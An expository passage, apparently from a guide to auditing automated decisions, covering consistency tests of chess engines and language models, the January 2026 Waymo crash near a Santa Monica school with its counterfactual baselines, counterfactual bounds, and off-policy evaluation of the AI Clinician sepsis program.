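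### Leela's contradictions at chess

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela using 400 search simulations per position. Leela scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Four changes to a position should each leave a player's score the same or almost the same.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Score differs by more than 0.1 | Score differs by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
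| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

The 400,000 positions came from master-level games. The researchers generated the boards without pawns at random and tested seven rotations and reflections of each, which gave them more chances to find contradictions in Leela's outputs.

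Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In one position, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After the researchers played that move, Leela's estimate fell to 0%. The drop alone didn't prove that the move was a mistake, because Black might already have been in a lost position, in which case the 68% was the error. But the board showed that the move was a blunder, because it gave White an opportunity for checkmate.

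Most of the contradictions reveal less about Leela's decisions. If Leela scores a position at 0.3 and its mirror image at 0.5, at least one score is wrong. But Leela may still choose the best move in both positions, in which case the regret is zero.

More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. With eight times as much search, the number of contradictions over recommended moves fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the contradiction. The researchers also tried a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered the positions that had produced the largest contradictions. It found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling, but fewer small ones. A low rate of contradictions in a random sample may therefore understate what someone looking for failures could find.

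Contradictions can also depend on how far ahead the program looks. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) repeats an earlier study that had found many contradictions in Stockfish when it looked only ten half-moves ahead. In one position from a Magnus Carlsen game, Stockfish put one side's advantage at 0.66 pawns on the original board and 2.17 pawns on the equivalent mirrored board when it looked 20 half-moves ahead. The two scores roughly agreed when it looked 25 or more half-moves ahead. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, the contradictions always disappeared once Stockfish looked far enough ahead.

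Martin and colleagues traced most of the differences to the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves, which changes when the board is reflected. They call this a feature of the search, not a bug. That is fair to the code, but someone who relied on the early score could still have been misled. An overseer should therefore test a program with the same time limit and settings it used for the disputed decision.

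### Bail decisions and forecasts by the models of 2023

Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI language model, whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. For each suspect they wrote ten variants with a better or worse criminal record. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail to the real suspect but granted it to a variant with a worse record.

The models contradicted themselves more often when they forecast future events. The probabilities of an event and of its opposite should add up to 100%, but when GPT-3.5-turbo was asked for them separately, the total was off by more than 20 percentage points in 53% of pairs. For the stronger GPT-4, this happened in 11% of pairs. On a harder check involving conditional probabilities, GPT-4 still had large contradictions in 59% of cases.

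Telling GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering cut the rate of large contradictions between its answers to opposite questions from 11% to 3%. But the rate for differently worded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Improving on one check did not mean the model had become more consistent in general.

### Measuring contradictions by a guaranteed profit

Different checks produce gaps of different kinds, which are hard to compare. Economists have a common unit for them, the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecaster. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give an example from forecasts of a stock's return on the next day:

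- The probability of a fall of up to one standard deviation was 40.00%.
- The probability of a rise of less than one standard deviation was 38.33%.
- The probability that one or the other would happen was 81.67%.

The first two probabilities add up to only 78.33%. If each probability is the price of a ticket that pays $1 when the event happens, a bettor can buy the first two tickets for 78.33 cents and sell the third for 81.67 cents. If the return falls in either range, one of the bought tickets pays the dollar that the bettor owes on the sold one. Otherwise no ticket pays, so the bettor keeps 3.34 cents whatever the stock does.

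Write pᵢ for the stated probability of event i and bᵢ for the stake on it, with a negative stake for a sale. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee when the stakes total at most $1:

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i)$$

In the example, the bettor stakes a third of a dollar on each ticket and makes 1.11 cents. Andrews and Sarkar show that the measure equals the distance to the nearest set of probabilities without a contradiction, so at least one of the three forecasts must be wrong by at least 1.11 percentage points. A linear program finds the best stakes, and anyone can then use them to prove the error with arithmetic.

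The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a bettor can guarantee a profit against a set of forecasts if and only if no probability distribution fits them all. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that if a model passes this test, no further test of the same answers can show that they are incoherent.

An earlier version of the measure, from Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, gives more weight to contradictions near 0% and 100%. If a model assigns p to an event and q to its opposite, the violation is

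$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

If a model gives an event a 50% probability and its opposite 60%, the total is ten points over 100%, and the violation score is about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failure. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but their score is about 0.06. The reasoning model o1-mini failed on 58% of the opposite pairs drawn from prediction-market questions.

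### Tests on the models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models still contradict themselves. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, asking about each event in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked against the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, to 20 cents against the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so randomness was not the main cause of its contradictions. Irrelevant remarks, such as one that the user's phone battery was at 70%, also made it less coherent.

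When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events at once, the contradictions almost vanished. This may help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports much better results, with every model's probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes adding up to about 100% in at least 99% of events. An overseer looking for contradictions should ask the questions separately, since a model given them together can make its answers consistent.

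In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues asked a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news for the probability of an event and, separately, of its opposite. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but their sum was off by about 22 percentage points (root mean square). Consistency can also vary with the type of question. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 was consistent on all the logic questions that required several linked steps, but on only half of those with one negation inside another.

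### Which answer is wrong

When two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Yuan and colleagues imagine a forecaster that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Changing both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, the change improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it less accurate.

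The reasoning behind forecasts can help correct contradictions between them. Yuan and colleagues trained a small language model to read GPT-5.1's reasoning on a group of related questions and revise the probabilities together. This removed 82–90% of the inconsistency and cut the forecasting error by 9.3%, compared with only 2.7% without the reasoning. An untrained model given the same task made the forecasts perfectly consistent but 4% less accurate.

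A system can also be consistently wrong. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several of their checks. Andrews notes that a model can satisfy every axiom of rational decision-making and still have terrible beliefs or goals. However, among the 15 models in the stock test, the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This is some reason to prefer a coherent model, but it is weak evidence about whether any one of its decisions is correct.

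Sometimes a test fails because the rule is wrong, not the system's decision. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 metamorphic tests of three older language models, which failed 18% of them on average. When the researchers examined 937 failures by hand, only about 62% were real faults, partly because rewording a sentence can change its meaning. Fluri and colleagues' rule that an extra offence shouldn't help a defendant get bail is also partly a legal principle, since it is logically possible that people with longer records are more likely to appear in court.

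For some disputed decisions, nobody knows a useful rule. The commentators on move 37 could have reflected the board and checked that AlphaGo chose the reflected move. But AlphaGo could have made the same mistake on both boards, and the commentators had no rule connecting the value of the move to anything they already knew.

### Building checks around one disputed decision

Yuan and colleagues looked for contradictions around a single forecast by having a language model write related questions about the opposite event, the full set of alternatives, or a chain of events in which each implies the next. An overseer can do something similar for a decision by listing the estimates it depends on and looking for other questions whose answers constrain them.

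Suppose an ambulance program sends a crew over a bridge and estimates the trip at 14 minutes. The dispatcher insists that the ring road was faster, but the program's estimate for that route is 16 minutes. The overseer restores the data and settings the program had at the time and asks it four more questions, each separately. Where a question splits a route into two legs, the second leg starts when the ambulance would have finished the first.

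| Question | What must hold | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The same call with the address written differently | Same route and time | Bridge, 14 minutes |
| The same call, but the crew may not use a street that is on neither route | Same route and time | Bridge, 14 minutes |
| The bridge route in two legs | The legs add up to 14 minutes | 6 + 8 = 14 |
| The ring road in two legs | The legs add up to 16 minutes | 5 + 8 = 13 |

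The program passes the first three checks, which does not prove that the bridge was the right choice. It fails the fourth, so its estimates for the ring road can't all be correct. This affects the decision because, if the estimate for the bridge is right, choosing the bridge lost a minute if the ring road takes 13 minutes but was sound if it takes 16. If the two legs had added up to 15 minutes, the estimates for the ring road would still have contradicted each other, but the bridge would have been faster by either one.

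The overseer can then split the ring road at other points. If the legs add up to about 13 minutes every time, the original 16 looks like the error. It might still be right, for example if the program adds a justified allowance for delays only on longer journeys. To find out, the overseer needs to know how long ambulances take on the ring road at that time of day, which the service's trip records may show.

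## Asking what someone else would have done in the same incident

An overseer can check a program's decision by asking what another driver, doctor or judge would have done in the same incident, and whether the outcome would have been better. The answer is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if the action had been different. Arguments about accidents usually take this form, and the answer depends heavily on who the other person is assumed to be.

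### The Santa Monica crash

On January 23, 2026, one of Waymo's driverless taxis hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. At about 8:30 a.m., the taxi dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned onto 24th Street with no one inside. Five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the fifth car and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The taxi, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

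The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. The local outlet Santa Monica Next infers in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that the taxi had probably been speeding moments before. That doesn't follow from the published figures, because a car leaving the slower zone at 15 mph needs only gentle acceleration to gain 2 mph in the next 8 metres. The taxi's speed record would show whether it had been speeding.

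Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* presents the crash as evidence of how safe its system is. Waymo says the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and cut the taxi's speed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using a model of human driving, the company estimates that a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at that speed carries more than five times as much energy as one at 6 mph.

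Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, doesn't dispute that the taxi reacted quickly. But in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026), he argues that a careful and competent driver would already have slowed down, because such a driver adjusts to visible risks and a child running out from between cars is an ordinary event at school drop-off. He makes the same point about a crash six days earlier, in which a robotaxi from another company, Zoox, hit a car door as it opened. A careful driver who sees that someone has just parked may slow down or move over before the door opens.

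Koopman wrote this about a week after the Santa Monica crash, and acknowledged that nobody outside the companies knew whether their cars had adapted to the scene. The NTSB's figures don't settle the question. The taxi was 8 mph below the limit, but it could have been driving cautiously or just still speeding up after the turn.

The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is asking Koopman's question as well as Waymo's. In its *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the investigation on January 28, it asks whether the taxi exercised "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. According to Waymo's reply, the evidence NHTSA requested includes video from the 30 seconds before contact, the paths the system was planning to take and an explanation of its decision-making. The paths should show whether the system planned to speed up. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, also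 wants Waymo to release the video because it might show what the girl was doing before she emerged, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human*.

The NTSB is investigating separately and had not determined the probable cause when it published its preliminary report in March. Neither the NTSB nor NHTSA appears to have announced a conclusion by early December 2026. The two agencies also describe the scene differently. NHTSA wrote that the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, while NTSB investigators, who had video from a school camera, described a queue of traffic. An overseer has to resolve such differences before asking what anyone else would have done in the same situation.

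### The reference driver in Waymo's comparison

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo tests new software against a computer model of an attentive human driver. The model is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Engineers simulate situations in which another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light, and put both Waymo's system and the model through each one. To pass, the system has to do at least as well as the model across groups of similar situations. Doing worse than the model in one incident would therefore not by itself breach Waymo's rule.

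The standard is demanding in some ways. The model represents a driver who never looks away from the road, although all real drivers do at times. It also simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses the best of the three results, while a person would have to choose one on the spot.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) tested the system and the model on reconstructions of fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona. In each simulation, one of them replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's dangerous move.

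| | Collisions prevented, out of 16 | Reduction in serious injury risk |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's system | 12 | 93% |
| NIEON model | 10 | 84% |

The model also made five of its six remaining collisions less severe, but it did not beat Waymo's system in any of the 16 cases.

The researchers work for Waymo, and a difference of two collisions in 16 is small. The sample also contains only conflicts that ended in a death with a human driving, so it can't show whether the system fails in conflicts that people handle easily.

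The larger limitation, which the researchers state themselves, is that their study measures only how well a driver avoids a collision once in a conflict, not how well the driver stays out of conflicts. The Santa Monica comparison has the same limitation because it covers only what an attentive driver would have done from the moment the girl appeared, with the taxi already travelling at 17 mph.

### What a lower speed would have changed

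Some simple physics shows how much the starting speed matters. Suppose that an attentive driver takes 1 second to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s². Both figures are assumptions made for this example, not measurements from the crash. At speed v, with response time t and braking b, the car stops after a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 17 mph, or 7.6 metres per second, the driver travels 7.6 metres before braking and another 1.3 metres while slowing to 14 mph. For the result to match Waymo's figure, the girl must have been about 8.9 metres ahead when she appeared. A driver who approached at 12 mph would have stopped after about 7.4 metres, 1.5 metres short of her.

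Under the same assumptions and from the same distance, Waymo's system must have begun braking after about 0.7 seconds, since the car hit the girl at 6 mph.

| Speed on approach | Attentive driver (1 second) | Waymo's system (0.7 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at 14 mph | Hits her at 6 mph |
| 15 mph | Hits her at 8 mph | Stops 1.0 metre short |
| 12 mph | Stops 1.5 metres short | Stops 3.1 metres short |

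On these figures, the fast response that Waymo praises would have prevented the collision at 15 mph, the limit that had applied 40 feet earlier. Different assumptions would change the threshold, but Waymo's claim about the attentive driver and Koopman's claim about the careful driver can both be true.

In the table, the girl is 8.9 metres away at every speed, which is artificial. If the taxi had driven the previous 50 metres at 12 mph, it would have been almost 15 metres further back when she ran out. She was crossing from the taxi's left and it hit her with its right side, so she had nearly cleared it. A taxi arriving a second later would probably have missed her, even without braking.

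On another morning, that kind of luck could just as easily favour the faster car, because a slower one might reach a child that the faster one would already have passed. To judge the choice of speed by what could be known beforehand, the overseer has to consider all the moments at which a child might have run out, not only the one at which this girl did. Over all those moments the slower car is safer, because it needs less distance to stop. Slowing from 17 to 12 mph for 100 metres would have added 5.5 seconds to the trip, and the taxi had no passengers to delay. If the system could tell it was beside a line of cars dropping off children, it is hard to see what would have justified the higher speed.

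### Choosing the baseline

The person in the comparison could also be an average driver. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. The human figure includes people who are drunk, drowsy or distracted. For this crash, KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quotes Riggs, a University of San Francisco researcher, who notes that many people speed in school zones and that a faster car would have hit the girl much harder.

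Each baseline answers a different question about the same 17 mph:

| Baseline | Question | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An average driver | Would a typical person have done more harm? | Probably yes |
| An attentive driver who starts at 17 mph | Did the taxi react too slowly? | No, if Waymo's model is right |
| A careful driver on the whole approach | Was the taxi going too fast for the scene? | Probably yes |
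| The speed limit | Was the taxi's speed legal? | Yes at 17 mph in the 25-mph zone; unknown for the 15-mph zone |
| The taxi's usual behaviour | Did something go wrong on this trip? | Unknown without records of similar trips |
| The best available action | Could the taxi have done better with what it knew? | Probably yes, by slowing down or avoiding the street |

These verdicts don't contradict each other. If the taxi drove as Waymo's cars normally do at drop-off time, an engineer would find no malfunction, but a regulator might find that the normal behaviour is itself a mistake. That finding would be more serious because it would apply to the whole fleet, which NHTSA puts at about 3,067 vehicles.

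The careful driver is the hardest baseline to define. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay in a transport newsletter, points out that two professional drivers may pass the same school at different speeds without either being at fault. If people decide what a careful driver would have done only after a crash, they can always say that a careful driver would have gone slower, and no automated car could ever be cleared. This is the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found in ratings of medical decisions.

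The essay nevertheless concludes that hindsight is a weak defence in this case. The school zone, the hour, the crossing guard and the children were visible before the girl ran out, and any experienced driver would recognise them as warnings. The essay recommends setting firm rules in advance for places like school zones. Elsewhere, companies would have to disclose what the car perceived and how it responded, and regulators would commit not to treat every bad outcome as proof of fault.

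An overseer can also reduce hindsight bias by not telling the people who set the baseline what happened. For example, the overseer could show professional drivers a video of the taxi's approach that stops before the girl appears, mixed with videos of uneventful streets, and ask how fast they would drive in each. The taxi's speed would fall outside the range of careful driving if nearly all of them chose 12 mph or less, but not if their answers ran from 10 to 20 mph.

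Changing Lanes also objects that if a stricter standard delays the spread of cars that are safer than average, people who may be drunk or exhausted will drive those miles instead. This is a reason to let the cars operate, but it has no bearing on whether 17 mph was the right speed. A regulator can accept that a fleet saves lives overall and still find that one of its decisions was a mistake.

### Reconstructing a single case

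The stopping-distance calculation was a simple example of counterfactual inference, which has three steps:

1. **Infer the hidden circumstances.** The impact speed of 14 mph showed how far away the girl must have been.
2. **Change the action.** The approach speed became 12 mph, and everything else stayed the same.
3. **Predict the result.** The car stopped 1.5 metres short.

Often the evidence fits several sets of hidden circumstances, and the first step then gives a probability for each. Write u for the hidden circumstances and f(a, u) for the outcome that action a produces in them. If someone took action a and saw outcome y, the probability that action a′ would have led to outcome y′ is

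$$P(Y_{a'}=y' \mid a, y) = \sum_{u\,:\,f(a',u)=y'} P(u \mid a, y)$$

A rollout draws new chance events for each simulated continuation, whereas this calculation keeps the ones that occurred in the incident, so the two methods answer different questions. In a footnote to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) distinguishes what would happen if people adopted another policy from what would have happened to one particular individual. The second question requires a complete causal model, meaning a rule f that gives the outcome of every action in all possible hidden circumstances.

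For a braking car, most of that rule comes from physics, but physics doesn't cover the girl's behaviour. If the car had been slower, she might have noticed it and waited, or judged that she had more time and walked across. In medicine the rule is usually unknown, and it can't be recovered from data on outcomes, however much there is.

### Why outcome data can't settle a single case

Suppose treatments A and B each save half of patients with a disease. A program chose A for one patient, who died. The family wants to know whether the patient would have lived with B.

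Every patient belongs to one of four hidden types, depending on whether they would live or die under each treatment. Let q be the share who would die with A and live with B. Half of all patients die with A, so the share who would die with either treatment is ½ − q. Half live with B, so the share who would live with either is also ½ − q. That leaves a share of q who would live with A and die with B. All four shares are zero or more for any q from 0 to ½.

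The patient died with A, so they belong to one of the two types who die with A. Those types together make up half of all patients, so the chance that this patient would have lived with B is q divided by ½, or 2q. This can be anything from 0 to 1.

| | q = 0 | q = ¼ | q = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would live with either treatment | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Would live only with A | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Would live only with B | 0% | 25% | 50% |
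| Would die with either treatment | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Chance that a patient who died with A would have lived with B | 0% | 50% | 100% |

A trial with a million patients would give the same result in all three columns, because half of the patients in each group would survive. Each patient receives only one treatment, so nobody observes which of the four types that patient is.

Choosing A had zero regret in every column, because A and B offered the same chance of survival and the program could not see the patient's type. An overseer who only wants to judge the choice ex ante therefore doesn't need to know q. But the family is asking what caused the death, and a court deciding on compensation might ask the same question.

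The range narrows when the treatments differ in how well they work. If A saves a share a of patients and B saves a share b, the chance that a patient who died with A would have lived with B lies between

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{b-a}{1-a}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \min\left(1,\ \frac{b}{1-a}\right)$$

If treatment A saves 50% of patients and treatment B saves 80%, a patient who died with A would have had at least a 60% chance of surviving with B. More detailed data on the patient can raise that minimum. If a blood test shows that the patient belongs to a group in which A saves 10% and B saves 90%, the chance would have been at least 89%.

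### The Gumbel-max assumption

To get a single number instead of a range, researchers have to assume something about how a patient's outcomes under different treatments are related. A common choice comes from *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019). In a Gumbel-max model, every patient has one hidden random number Gᵢ for each possible outcome i. The numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. If treatment a gives outcome i a probability of pᵢ(a), the patient's outcome is the one with the highest total:

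$$Y_a = \arg\max_i\,\left[\log p_i(a) + G_i\right]$$

Because the hidden numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, each outcome comes out highest with exactly the probability pᵢ(a), so the model always matches the trial data. To find out what another treatment would have done, a researcher keeps the hidden numbers that fit the actual outcome and replaces the probabilities with those for the other treatment.

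In the family's case, A and B have the same probabilities, so the totals and the outcome stay the same, and the model gives the patient no chance of surviving with B. If B saved 80% of patients, the model would give a 60% chance, the lowest value the data allow.

These answers follow from counterfactual stability, the assumption that an outcome can change only if the new action makes some other outcome more likely relative to the one that occurred. This assumption can be wrong. Suppose that two kinds of bacteria cause the disease, each in half of all patients, and that A kills only the first kind and B only the second. Everyone who died with A would then have lived with B, but a Gumbel-max model that did not include the kind of bacteria would predict that they all would still have died.

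### Giving a range instead of a number

In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) criticise the habit of trusting the answer from a single causal model, typically Gumbel-max. They instead calculate the lowest and highest probabilities across many causal models that fit the data. They also account for limited data, which makes even the success rate of each treatment uncertain.

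The second kind of uncertainty can change the conclusion. Suppose A's survival rate could be anywhere from 45% to 55%, and B's from 75% to 85%. With the central estimates of 50% and 80%, the formula above gives at least a 60% chance that a patient who died with A would have lived with B. Across the full ranges, however, that chance could be as low as 44%. An overseer who used only the central estimates would be wrong to conclude that B would probably have saved the patient.

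Their method covers decisions made in sequence, such as the daily doses in a course of treatment. The number of hidden types grows extremely fast here. With ten possible patient conditions and four possible doses, there are 10<sup>40</sup> types at each step. Lally and colleagues derive formulas for the bounds, so a computer doesn't have to search through all the types.

The method uses the bounds to look for the smallest set of changes to a program's actions that would have led to a good enough result under every model considered. In one example, a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The best estimate may suggest that changing one dose would have saved the patient, while other models that fit the data equally well imply that the patient would have died anyway. In that case, the method rejects the single change and looks for a larger set that works under all the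 models.

Their bounds still depend on assumptions. Lally and colleagues note that without any, the range for each step is often close to 0 to 1, and the uncertainty grows with each step. If recovery required five successful steps in a row, each with at least a 60% chance, the guaranteed minimum chance of all five succeeding would be only about 8%. They therefore assume counterfactual stability, and also monotonicity, which means that seeing an outcome occur can't make it less likely in the counterfactual case. With the two equally effective treatments, stability alone makes the answer 0 again, as in the Gumbel-max model, and that answer is still wrong if there are two kinds of bacteria.

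An overseer who receives such a range should therefore ask which assumptions produced it and whether a doctor who knows the disease finds them believable. If nobody can defend those assumptions, the overseer can still ask how patients like this one do on average under each treatment, which doesn't depend on hidden types.

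## Estimating decision quality from past records

An overseer can ask how well a kind of decision turns out on average, even when nobody can say what another action would have done in one case. Hospitals and courts keep records of thousands of similar cases, but people, not the program, made most of those decisions. Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made under one policy to estimate how another would perform. An overseer can use it to compare a program's treatment choices with doctors' choices before the program has treated anyone.

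### Reweighting the records

Suppose a program would give drug A to every patient with a certain infection. In the past records, doctors gave A to half of the patients with mild cases but only a tenth of those with severe cases.

| Patients | Number | Received A | Survived with A | Weight of each A record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1,000 | 500 | 450 | 2 |
| Severe | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 10 |

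Of the 600 patients who received A, 500 (83%) survived. That rate overstates how well the program would do, because most of those patients had mild infections. Importance weighting corrects the imbalance by making each record stand for all the similar patients to whom the program would have given the drug. The estimated survival rate is then (2 × 450 + 10 × 50) / 2,000, or 70%.

In general, write β(a | s) for the probability that the doctors choose action a for a patient in condition s, and π(a | s) for the probability that the program does. With N records, in which rᵢ is 1 if patient i survived and 0 if not, the program's estimated value is

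$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\beta(a_i \mid s_i)}\,r_i$$

Large weights make the estimate fragile. One more death among the severe patients who received A would lower it by half a percentage point, five times as much as one more death among the mild patients.

When treatment involves a series of choices, the weights multiply. If doctors choose the program's preferred treatment one time in ten, each matching record counts ten times. After five such choices, only one record in 100,000 matches, and it counts 100,000 times. A database of 17,000 patients has about a one-in-six chance of containing any match. If it contains exactly one and that patient survived, the formula gives a survival rate of almost 600%.

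Researchers often use weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N, so the estimate cannot exceed 100%. But if only one record matches, the estimate is either 0% or 100%, depending on that patient's outcome.

### Adding a model of outcomes

The doubly robust method starts from a model's predictions and uses the weighted records only to correct them. Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, use this form for a single decision:

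$$\hat V_{DR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat r(s_i,\pi) + \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\beta(a_i \mid s_i)}\bigl(r_i - \hat r(s_i,a_i)\bigr)\right]$$

Here r̂(s, a) is the predicted outcome of action a, and r̂(s, π) is the prediction for whatever the program would do.

Suppose the model correctly predicts that 90% of mild patients survive with A, but wrongly predicts 60% for severe patients. The model's predictions alone would give the program a survival rate of 75%. Among the 100 severe patients who received A, the model predicted 60 survivors, but only 50 survived. Each of these patients has a weight of 10, so the shortfall of 10 survivors takes 100 off the predicted total for 2,000 patients. This lowers the estimate by 5 percentage points, to 70%.

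The method is called "doubly robust" because it tolerates an error in either the model or the weight, but not in both. If the model had been right, there would have been no shortfall to correct, so a wrong weight would not have affected the estimate. If both are wrong, the estimate is wrong too. For example, with the same faulty prediction and a weight of 5 instead of 10, the estimate would be 72.5%.

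Nobody knows the exact probability that a doctor would have chosen a given treatment, so researchers have to estimate it from the records.

Neither formula works for an action that the doctors never chose. For actions they chose rarely, Xiang and colleagues suggest paying clinicians or language models to guess the outcomes. The guesses are used only in the prediction r̂, so bad guesses make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. In a simulated clinic, spending a fixed budget on well-chosen guesses cut the mean squared error by 21% compared with using none. In an education example, where the guesses came from a language model, the error fell by 11%.

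### The AI Clinician

The most debated use of off-policy evaluation in medicine concerns sepsis. Doctors treat the dangerously low blood pressure it can cause with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but the best doses are uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a program that learned doses from intensive-care records at one teaching hospital. The program sorted patients' conditions into 750 categories and chose one of 25 dose combinations every four hours. It scored survival as 100 and death as −100.

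The researchers tested the program on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, using weighted importance sampling. Its median estimated score was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones. This is weaker evidence for the program than it seems, because a stable patient for whom the doctors and the program both choose no drugs counts as a match and will probably survive anyway.

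*Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) points out that in most of the 500 versions of the model built for the original study, a policy of never giving anyone either treatment scored higher than the doctors. Importance weighting can produce this result even if no patient benefits from going untreated. Suppose 60 mild patients get no drugs and 57 of them survive, while 40 severe patients get drugs and 20 survive. The doctors' survival rate is 77%. To score the no-drug policy, the method discards everyone who received a drug, which leaves only the mild patients and gives an estimate of 95%.

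Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician benefited in the same way. If it disagreed with the doctors about the hardest cases, those cases would drop out of its score but stay in the doctors' score. Jeter and colleagues also trained their own version on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. For one patient, it recommended no treatment for hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum.

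The program's developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that the no-drug score reflected only the healthiest patients, but pointed out that their program recommended more vasopressors than the doctors gave, so it was not exploiting that flaw. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues used a different model and far fewer patients, and picked out a single case. In 513 of the 750 conditions, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment.

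The reply shows that the AI Clinician was not just withholding treatment, but it doesn't show that the score of 84.5 is reliable. In the other 237 conditions, a single matching step would multiply a record's weight by at least 20. The patients' records averaged about 14 steps, so even if the doctors and the program agreed half the time at every step, only about one record in 16,000 would match throughout. Komorowski and colleagues themselves wrote that little can be inferred where the two policies differ, which is where an overseer wants to know who was right. They also said the program was nowhere near ready for clinical use.

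Later researchers drew different conclusions. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) reports that a successor, AI Clinician II, beat both the original and the doctors on three off-policy estimates, one of them doubly robust. The researchers capped the weight of a single patient's record at 10 billion, which suggests how extreme the weights can get. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) rejects off-policy evaluation for sepsis because an obviously bad policy can get a very high score.

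Training a program on past records may lead it to favour unusual treatments. *How Consistent are Clinicians* (2024) cites earlier research suggesting that, for severely ill patients, common treatments have consistently poor results in the records, while a rare one may look excellent by chance. A program that picks the treatment with the best estimated result could then recommend something dangerous, and there would be few records to check the recommendation against.

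### Vasopressin and the trial that followed

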